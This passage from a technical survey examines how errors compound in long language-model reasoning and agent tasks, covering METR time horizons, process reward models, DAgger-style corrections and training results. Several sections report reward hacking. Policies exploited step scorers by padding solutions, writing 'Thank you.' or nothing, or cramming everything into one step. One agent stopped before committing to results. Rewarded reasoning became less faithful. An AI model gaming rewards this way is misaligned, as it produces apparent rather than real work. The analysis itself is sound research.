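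In 2025, some models already had error rates near that level on simple tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words for the running total in a single turn and measured the longest list they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six words without writing out its reasoning. If one wrong addition always made the final answer wrong, GPT-5's error rate was about 0.01% per word.

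A list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel, so 2,176 words may not require 2,176 sequential steps. The team therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are thought to be harder to parallelize. Even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but thinking greatly increased the number they could multiply.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple statistical model with a constant hazard rate fitted METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. A constant hazard rate means that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each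 minute of human work. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about one quarter close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

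Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours), but it was above 20%. People may correct more of their mistakes, but combining the results of people with different abilities could also produce this pattern.

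### What a falling hazard can mean

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who in January had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard model of survival times in which the hazard can change. If T is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task, the chance of success is

2^(−(t/T)^k)

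The hazard is constant when k is 1, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but k hardly changed.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
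| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling hazard makes agents more reliable on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and less reliable on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes with a constant hazard but 37 seconds with a falling one (a Weibull distribution with k = 0.6). METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain.

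A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the falling hazard even if agents never recover from their mistakes, so the falling hazard doesn't establish that they do. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours. An agent that never recovers from a mistake succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of nine-hour tasks. From these combined rates, it would appear to have a 29% chance of failing in the first hour and only a 9% chance in the ninth, if it gets that far. The apparent chance of failure falls because nearly all the agent's successes on the longest tasks are on easy ones. Ord had described this effect in his first paper.

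The same problem arises if human time is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeded on 99% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 86% of 30-minute tasks. If the longer tasks are almost as easy for the agent as the shorter ones, its success rate hardly falls, so the hazard appears to drop.

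METR's data record whether each run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so estimates of the hazard rate come from comparing short tasks with long ones. To find out whether an agent becomes more or less error-prone as it works, researchers would have to mark the first fatal mistake in each run, along with the mistakes the agent corrected.

### Tasks that take people days

Time horizons are hard to interpret, but they have grown quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and finds that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

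The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely, and the human times for the longest ones were often guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time is much more certain and changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

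In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. At that pace, a time horizon of 12 hours in early March would have grown to about 48 hours by early November, though this is an extrapolation.

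These results contradict the claim that chains of reasoning beyond some fixed length must fail. If the chance of failure per minute of human work were constant, it would be 1.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 59-minute horizon, and about 0.1% for a model with a 12-hour horizon. A model with a fixed error rate and no way to recover would still fail on long enough tasks, but the horizon has increased about twelvefold between these two models.

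The assumption that models never correct themselves also looks wrong for agents. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 12-hour task. If any wrong token caused the task to fail, the agent would need an error rate below 0.0007% per token to succeed half the time. More likely, many of its mistakes are harmless or it repairs them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' growing success on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

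However, software gives an agent unusually good information about its mistakes, because programs crash and tests fail. In METR's update, models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that writes 94 + 30 = 114 in a chain of thought gets no error message, so a long time horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence that the model would notice the mistake.

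## Whether step scores stay accurate as the model changes

A chain of thought produces no error messages, but a PRM could supply them by giving a low score to a line such as 94 + 30 = 114. This works only if the PRM is accurate in the states the model reaches. DAgger assumes an expert who is right in every state the learner reaches. A PRM, however, learns from a fixed set of traces written by earlier models, and the learner's own traces become less like these as it trains.

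The performance difference lemma's guarantee depends on the PRM's error in the states the learner currently visits, which a test on the PRM's training data does not measure. A PRM can therefore suffer from distribution shift, just as a cloned driving policy does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this problem for reward models in general and treats reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing the task, as one form of distribution shift.

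### How a PRM's scores go wrong

The simplest reason step scores lose accuracy is that the traces change. A PRM trained on short solutions may have had no examples in which the model tries two methods, abandons the first and checks its answer. Harder problems have a similar effect. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) multiplied a PRM's step scores into one score per solution and compared it with whether the final answer was correct. The two agreed reasonably well on problems from MATH but much less well on two harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores. Multiplication may explain part of this, since 20 steps scored 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36.

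*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critics, which are models that estimate the value of a partial solution. One outputs a number directly, and the other generates its assessment as text. The generative critic was only modestly more accurate on familiar data, but on AIME problems, which were furthest from the training data, its squared error was less than half the other critic's. The paper uses this to explain why the gap between the policies trained with the two critics widened during training.

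Another weakness of labels made from continuations is that they depend on the model that wrote the continuations. The incorrect line 94 + 30 = 114 gets a label of about 0.1 from a model that recovers in 10% of its attempts, and about 0.8 from one that recovers in 80%. Either label may not match the learner's own chance of recovering, which changes during training. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can be wrong even if a model can still reach the right answer from it.

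Optimisation makes any of these errors worse, because the policy moves towards the steps that the PRM overrates. Suppose the PRM overrates one kind of bad line, which the policy initially writes 1% of the time at a given point in a solution. If each update doubles the odds of that line, its share rises to 56% after seven updates and 91% after ten, while the PRM's error rate on the original traces stays at 1%.

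Agrawal and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a policy on the product of one PRM's scores. The policy's solutions averaged 0.51 under that PRM but 0.03 under a second one, and about 1.7% of its answers were right. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which trains agents to edit video, the step-level reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Rewarding written reasoning can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, since the model may learn to write whatever scores well.

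### Padding and the worst step

Adding up correctness scores rewards padding, just as adding up Q-values does. If a PRM scores each line of the pencil problem between −1 and 1 for correctness and gives 0.9 to any harmless restatement, such as "There are 4 classrooms," then each restatement adds 0.9 to the total.

| Trace | Scores | Sum | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.8 for each of 5 lines | 4.0 | 0.8 |
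| Spoiled solution | 0.8, 0.8, −0.9, −0.6, −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 6 restatements, then the spoiled solution | 0.9 for each restatement, then as above | 4.8 | −0.9 |
| 6 restatements and no answer | 0.9 for each of 6 lines | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the step scores are summed, six restatements are enough to raise the spoiled solution's score above the correct one's, and leaving out the solution altogether scores even higher. Averaging still rewards padding, which raises the spoiled solution's average from −0.12 to 0.44. Accurate advantages would remove the incentive to pad, because a restatement has an advantage of zero.

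Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose scoring a trace by its worst step, reasoning that one bad step is enough to spoil a solution. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score, and later steps get zero. In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights in a trace adding up to 1, and then sum as usual. When the temperature T is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. Padding then doesn't raise the spoiled solution's score, which stays at −0.9.

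They tested both rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about 8,000 problems from MATH and a PRM trained on human step labels. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With worst-step scores, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and accuracy reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers. On one of the tests, training with the PRM reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

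At training step 270, however, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The model had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Their PRM reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. A worst-step rule can't catch this, because the trace has no bad step. In another training variant they describe, which penalised solutions with many steps, the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step.

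Worst-step scoring has another drawback for a model that needs to learn to recover from mistakes. After the error 94 + 30 = 114, the trace's score cannot rise above −0.9. Later lines get the same credit whether they correct the sum or build on it, as long as none of them scores below −0.9. The rule discourages the first mistake but discards most of the information about what to do next, which DAgger's expert provides.

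### Tests of error detection

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions that 12 language models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each. About 30% of solutions were dropped because fewer than three experts agreed.

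The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A PRM that approves every step therefore scores zero. Among solutions with the right final answer, the labels mark a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. An outcome reward would reinforce the bad reasoning in these solutions.

Fan and colleagues published the following scores in September 2026. The average covers all four sets.

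| Model | Source of its training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K data | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | None, prompted only | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompted only | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
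| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Final answers | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, prompted only | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The first row shows how badly a PRM can fail on unfamiliar problems. Its average is also low because continuation labels measure the chance of success, while ProcessBench measures correctness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated labels, and concludes that real step annotations still matter for this test.

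A high F1 on ProcessBench is not enough to show that a PRM is safe to train against, because the benchmark's solutions are ordinary attempts at the problems, not ones written to earn a high score. The PRM of Cheng and colleagues had an F1 of 57.5, higher than any PRM evaluated in the original benchmark, but their policy still learned to exploit it.

ProcessBench also stops at the first error, because the correctness of later steps is often debatable. It therefore doesn't test a PRM in the states that follow a mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) covers some of these states. It contains 1,000 traces from tool-using agents, with human labels for all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, the steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something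 unrelated. The correction gets +1.

The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it agreed with the annotators on where the first error was, or that there was none, in only 65.8% of traces. On the longest quarter of traces in each dataset, accuracy on the first error fell by about 11 to 22 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on individual steps by about 4 to 13 points. Length is probably not the only cause, since harder tasks generally had longer traces and failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets.

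Fan and colleagues also found that the strongest models gave too many steps a +1. Undervaluing good steps slows learning, but approving bad ones is more dangerous for training because the policy can exploit those errors.

### A study that found no useful step reward

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of step reward and found none that worked. In one of their two tasks, the model works out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. In the other, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. About half the problems in each task have a missing or false premise, and on those the model should decline to draw a conclusion.

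They divided the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags. The rewards came from a language model judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with known ones, or from the policy's own uncertainty. They also tried rewarding the steps and the final answer separately, and mixing the two. None of this gave a useful learning signal on either task for any of three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They add that even plausible rewards were specific to one task.

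This warning applies to small models on hard tasks, and the paper gives no figures for the failed attempts. Inaccurate scores may not fully explain the failures, because rules that check known values should make few mistakes. Outcome rewards also failed on the price task, where all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. The models may have needed examples of good steps more than they needed scores, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% accuracy when the trainers added a correct worked solution to each group of its attempts.

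### Updating the scorer on fresh traces

DAgger handles changing states by collecting new labels in each round, and a trainer can do the same for a PRM. Human labels would make this very expensive, but PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), needs only a check of the final answer. In each round, the policy generates new traces, a program checks their answers, and the trainer updates the PRM on the results. The trainer then uses the PRM's scores and the outcome reward to update the policy.

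Step scores come from final answers by way of an implicit PRM, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced. It is a language model, π_φ, that the trainer compares with a fixed reference model, π_ref. The score of a token is

β · log [ π_φ(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ]

where β is a constant. The scores of all the tokens add up to a score for the whole trace, and a logistic function turns that total into a predicted probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts π_φ to make these predictions accurate. Afterwards every token has a score, although no one has labelled a step.

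The weakness is that training constrains only the total of the line scores. Suppose the spoiled pencil solution totals −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance of being right. Line scores of 0.2, 0.2, −2.5, 0.1 and 0 give that total and place the error on line 3, but five scores of −0.4 give the same total. Only comparisons with other traces can distinguish between the two sets of scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises this mismatch between training on whole traces and scoring partial ones. In tests by Fan and colleagues, an implicit PRM with 197,000 training examples reached an F1 of only 41.5 on ProcessBench.

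PRIME therefore does only part of what DAgger does. It keeps the scorer's training data close to the states the learner currently reaches, but the new labels record whether the answer was right, not what the model should have done at each step. Updating the scorer also takes extra compute, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for giving up on PRMs.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a second model to find the PRM's weak points. This model turns correct steps into incorrect ones, and the PRM learns to detect the errors. This can prepare the PRM for mistakes the policy hasn't made yet, though optimising the score may still lead the policy to mistakes the PRM misses.

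### Letting the final answer overrule the scorer

Checking the final answer can limit the damage from a bad PRM. When Cheng and colleagues added such checks for 10% of their problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the five tests, so the improvement in stability is the more convincing result. In another run, they doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions only at step 361. These solutions still ended in the right answer, and neither the checker nor the PRM penalised the repetition.

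*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* lowers the weight of the step-level reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, then trains on the outcome reward alone. This reduced reward hacking in its video-editing agents. On one type of task, the final score improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone throughout training.

VeriGate (Agrawal and colleagues, May 2026) uses a stricter rule. The model makes several attempts at each problem. If some succeed and others fail, only the final answers count. If all of them fail, training uses the PRM's scores instead, because ordinary outcome training learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails all of eight attempts 92% of the time. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in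 MATH.

The table gives that model's accuracy after training, averaged over six mathematics tests. Training on final answers alone gave 24.8%.

| How the PRM's scores enter training | PRM always on | PRM only when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step credit | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the gate, which made even the crude product score work. The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one. In percentage points, the gains over outcome training were 3.0 and 1.6.

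VeriGate credits each step with the sum of the PRM's scores from there to the end of the solution, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or scaling all the sums for a problem equally. But it can still gain by padding a single solution. Suppose two failed solutions, one with 5 lines and the other with 15, score 0.8 on every line. The average sum is 5.4, so every line of the short solution gets negative credit, while the first nine lines of the long one get positive credit. The gate limits this problem to questions on which every attempt fails, but these are also the hard questions on which PRMs tend to be least reliable.

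### Learning step judgements from outcomes

TIPS, which Fan and colleagues published in September 2026, aims to train a better scorer without step labels. A language model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that last prediction. If checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, training should reinforce careful checking.

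A bound from information theory supports this idea. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out internally before it starts writing. If P is the model's error rate on outcomes, then

information in Z about Y, given R ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and H_b(P) is the uncertainty about whether an event with probability P happens. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be right or wrong before the model writes anything (1 bit), the error rate is 10% (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The written reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. The bound can't exceed 1 bit, because the outcome has only two possible values. One bit is enough to show that a solution contains an error, but finding the error among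 ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how TIPS learns to locate mistakes.

The experiments are more persuasive. With only 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model from 60.3 to 85.2. The non-thinking version's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7, but it hardly improved when the model had to give its labels without writing out its reasoning first.

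TIPS can also fail through a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. On AgentProcessBench, TIPS improved accuracy on the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, and the best model reached 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent may fail because it left something out, in which case no single step in the trace is clearly wrong.

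The main experiments with TIPS used it to find errors and to choose among finished solutions, so they do not show whether a policy could learn to exploit its scores. Because TIPS needs only final answers to train, it could be updated continually on the policy's new traces, as PRIME does with its own scorer.

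## Training experiments with step rewards, final-answer rewards and expert corrections

An accurate scorer helps training only if the policy trained on its scores makes fewer mistakes. Even then, the improvement may not come from reducing compounding errors, because step scores and expert corrections can also teach a model skills it lacked. Comparing gains on short and long tasks can partly separate these explanations. A method that stops errors from compounding should help more on long tasks, so an equal gain at every length suggests another cause.

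Training can produce a larger gain on longer tasks without changing how one error affects the next. If training cuts the error rate at every step from 2% to 1%, and errors are independent both before and after, the success rate rises from 90% to 95% on tasks of 5 steps and from 36% to 61% on tasks of 50 steps. On tasks of 500 steps, it rises from 0.004% to 0.7%, which is a large relative gain but less than one percentage point. A more informative measure would be how accurate a model is on late steps after a correct start, before and after training.

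### Step rewards and final-answer rewards

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. They began with a model fine-tuned on human solutions and continued its training in three ways, each time sampling 96 candidates and fine-tuning on the ones they kept:

- Final-answer training kept a randomly chosen solution with the right answer.
- ORM training kept the solution that scored highest under an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), which learns from final answers to predict whether a solution will turn out right.
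- PRM training kept the highest-scoring line at each step, using a PRM trained on human step labels.

| Further training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, majority vote of 96 | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 4.4% |
| Final answer | 35.0% | 20.2% | 3.7% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 3.8% |

For the last column, a reward model picked one solution from 96, which lowers the figures for all four models.

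With one attempt per problem, PRM training reduced wrong answers by only 0.6 points more than final-answer training, which is well within the noise for a test of 1,319 problems. ORM training did better than both, even though the ORM was trained without step labels. The ORM seems to have learned to judge steps, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. It also learned from much more data, with 96 attempts at each of about 7,100 problems, while the step labels covered 1,560 solutions.

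The choice of reward affected reasoning more in models that had never trained on human solutions. After final-answer training, 12.4% of the correct answers from such a model contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% after ORM training. In one example, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number. Annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong, and the ranges that account for this disagreement overlap: 2.1% to 22.8% for final-answer training and 2.6% to 8.4% for ORM training.

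Step rewards had a much larger lead in a comparison from July 2026. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on GSM8K using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

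| Weight on process reward | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The 10-point lead is larger than the 7 points Setlur and colleagues gained with prover rewards. But the process reward used the intermediate results of a correct solution, while the final-answer reward used only the last number. The two training runs therefore differed in how much information they used as well as in when the reward was given. A fairer test would also give the reference solutions to the model trained with final-answer rewards, for example by fine-tuning it on them first.

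The process reward alone also did not improve the reasoning. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of traces were logically valid with the process reward alone and 40% with the final-answer reward alone, although the paper's abstract credits process training with more valid steps. The process-trained model wrote longer solutions and sometimes repeated steps or contradicted itself. The best mixture, with a weight of 0.9 on the process reward, produced valid traces 60% of the time. The difference between 22% and 40% is 10 versus 18 traces, so it could be due to chance, but the gap between 22% and 60% is too large to dismiss as chance.

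GSM8K is also poorly suited to studying how errors accumulate. Palandye and colleagues count that 89% of its test problems have reference solutions of five steps or fewer. Both comparisons pool problems of all lengths when reporting accuracy, so neither shows whether the advantage of step rewards grows with the number of steps.

### Corrections in long software tasks

Software agents take dozens of turns per task, so errors can build up over more steps. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. An agent has to find the fault, edit the code and submit a patch, and it succeeds if the patch passes the project's tests.

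Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on such tasks with a 30-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. They followed the DAgger procedure described earlier, and the teacher took a smaller share of the turns as training went on. In a variant they call AggreVaTe-style, the student acts for the first part of a run and the teacher finishes it. Unlike AggreVaTe itself, this variant trains the student on the teacher's actions rather than on their expected cost.

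| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style students beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 17 or 18 of the 466 tasks that would run. Distillation also trains on the student's own states, so the lead may come from the turns that the teacher took. Fine-tuning on the teacher's runs is a better comparison for judging the effect of the student's states, because it uses the same teacher. The DAgger-style students beat fine-tuning by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. Fine-tuning alone added 11.7 and 15.7 points, so most of the improvement came from plain imitation of the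 teacher.

The weak result for outcome reward is not a fair measure of the method, because Li and colleagues used it to train on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and without a teacher. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that training a model on its own runs does not reliably teach it behaviour it cannot already produce.

Li and colleagues found direct signs of distribution shift. They used reverse KL to measure how far each student's choices diverged from the teacher's in the states the student itself reached. With fine-tuning on the teacher's runs, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's states continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Their main results do not separate short runs from long ones, so it is unclear whether the higher success rate came from fewer accumulated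 errors.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, come closer to testing the effect of length. They have a student model start a task and an expert take over after a random number of turns, between 0 and 30. They keep only the runs that pass the tests and train the student on the expert's part of those runs. The 32-billion-parameter student, whose expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training.

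| Training data for the 32-billion-parameter student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same 2,961 runs, also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same mixture without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on the corrected runs worked better than training on the same number of full demonstrations from the same expert, so expert strength cannot explain the difference. But nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the training data still included the runs in which the agent repeated an action or kept reading files, which were 3.6% of the total.

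The fourth row bears on outcome rewards. Every run in the data ended in success, yet training on the student's own turns wiped out almost the whole benefit. Those turns included mistakes that the expert later repaired, and a reward for the whole run would have credited them too. (A 7-billion-parameter student did equally well with and without its own turns.)

To see how student and expert drift apart, the team converted the history of each run into a vector of numbers at every turn. The distance between the two sets of histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising slowly. This is what distribution shift predicts, although different histories are not necessarily worse ones. If the shift were what held the student back, corrections made late in a run should be the most useful. The team trained on equal numbers of runs from three ranges of takeover times,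 each mixed with as many full expert runs:

| Turn at which the expert took over | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 31.0% |
| 7 to 15 | 32.4% |
| 16 to 30 | 32.6% |

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that later switching helps more, but the whole range is 1.6 points, or eight tasks out of 500. The student scored 31.2% before this training. The figures fit no effect of length as well as they fit a small one. Late takeovers come only from tasks that the student had not finished by then, and those tasks may differ from the rest in difficulty.

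### How long the teacher should stay in control

In DAgger, the expert gives one action for each state. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests whether one action is enough. After ordinary fine-tuning on full demonstrations, the student attempts each task until a random turn, when the teacher takes over for one turn, a few turns, or the rest of the task. The student then trains on the teacher's turns together with demonstrations.

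The experiments cover questions that require searching Wikipedia (HotpotQA, up to 5 turns), command-line tasks (OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, up to 32 turns) and a household game (ALFWorld, up to 50 turns). The table gives percentage-point gains over the first fine-tuned student, calculated from the paper's comparisons.

| Task | Turn limit | More full demonstrations | One teacher turn | A few teacher turns | Teacher finishes |
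|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 (2 turns) | 1.6 |
| TB-Dev | 32 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 7.7 (3 turns) | 8.2 |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 2.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 (5 turns) | 4.0 |

If error accumulation were the main problem, corrections should have their largest advantage over extra demonstrations on the longest tasks. With the shortest corrections that met the paper's target for each task, the advantage was 0.5 points on HotpotQA, 5.4 on TB-Dev (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4) and 1.1 on ALFWorld (−1.5 to 3.8), so it did not rise steadily with the turn limit. This is weak evidence for or against error accumulation, because the students, teachers and skills also differed between tasks.

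Single-turn corrections did not improve results on the two longer tasks, probably because the study collected corrections only once, from a fixed student. If a student has gone to the wrong room, one label can teach it to turn back but not what to do after that, and the original student rarely gets that far on its own. DAgger would reach those states in its later rounds. Another reason on TB-Dev is that the corrected data replaced half of the original demonstrations, and a single turn contains much less to learn from than a full run.

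Having the teacher take only a few turns worked nearly as well as letting it finish. The researchers also tried using the teacher only where the student had failed and keeping only the continuations that succeeded, which cut the teacher's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Removing the last few turns of the longest successful continuations seemed to help further. The researchers suspect that a teacher that takes many turns to succeed has been struggling, so its late actions are poor examples.

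Corrections also took less computing than other training on the student's own runs. In a separate ALFWorld experiment, they raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 71.5% to 77.2% in 0.67 hours on an H100 chip, while on-policy distillation from the same teacher reached at most 72.9% in 9.9 hours. On HotpotQA, outcome-reward training needed about five times as much computing as corrections to reach the same accuracy. That comparison converts the teacher's fees into computing time but excludes the teacher's own training. According to an earlier summary of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, corrections with a tenth of the demonstrations matched a published agent on the command-line tasks that used all of the demonstrations plus reinforcement learning.

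### Teachers with extra information

The largest gain from corrections comes from an experiment in *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024), in which the teacher has information that the student lacks. The method is called LEAP. The student, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, plays ALFWorld, and GPT-4o corrects its actions in failed games. GPT-4o has access to the locations of the objects and the actions that would solve the task, and is instructed to use this information without revealing it.

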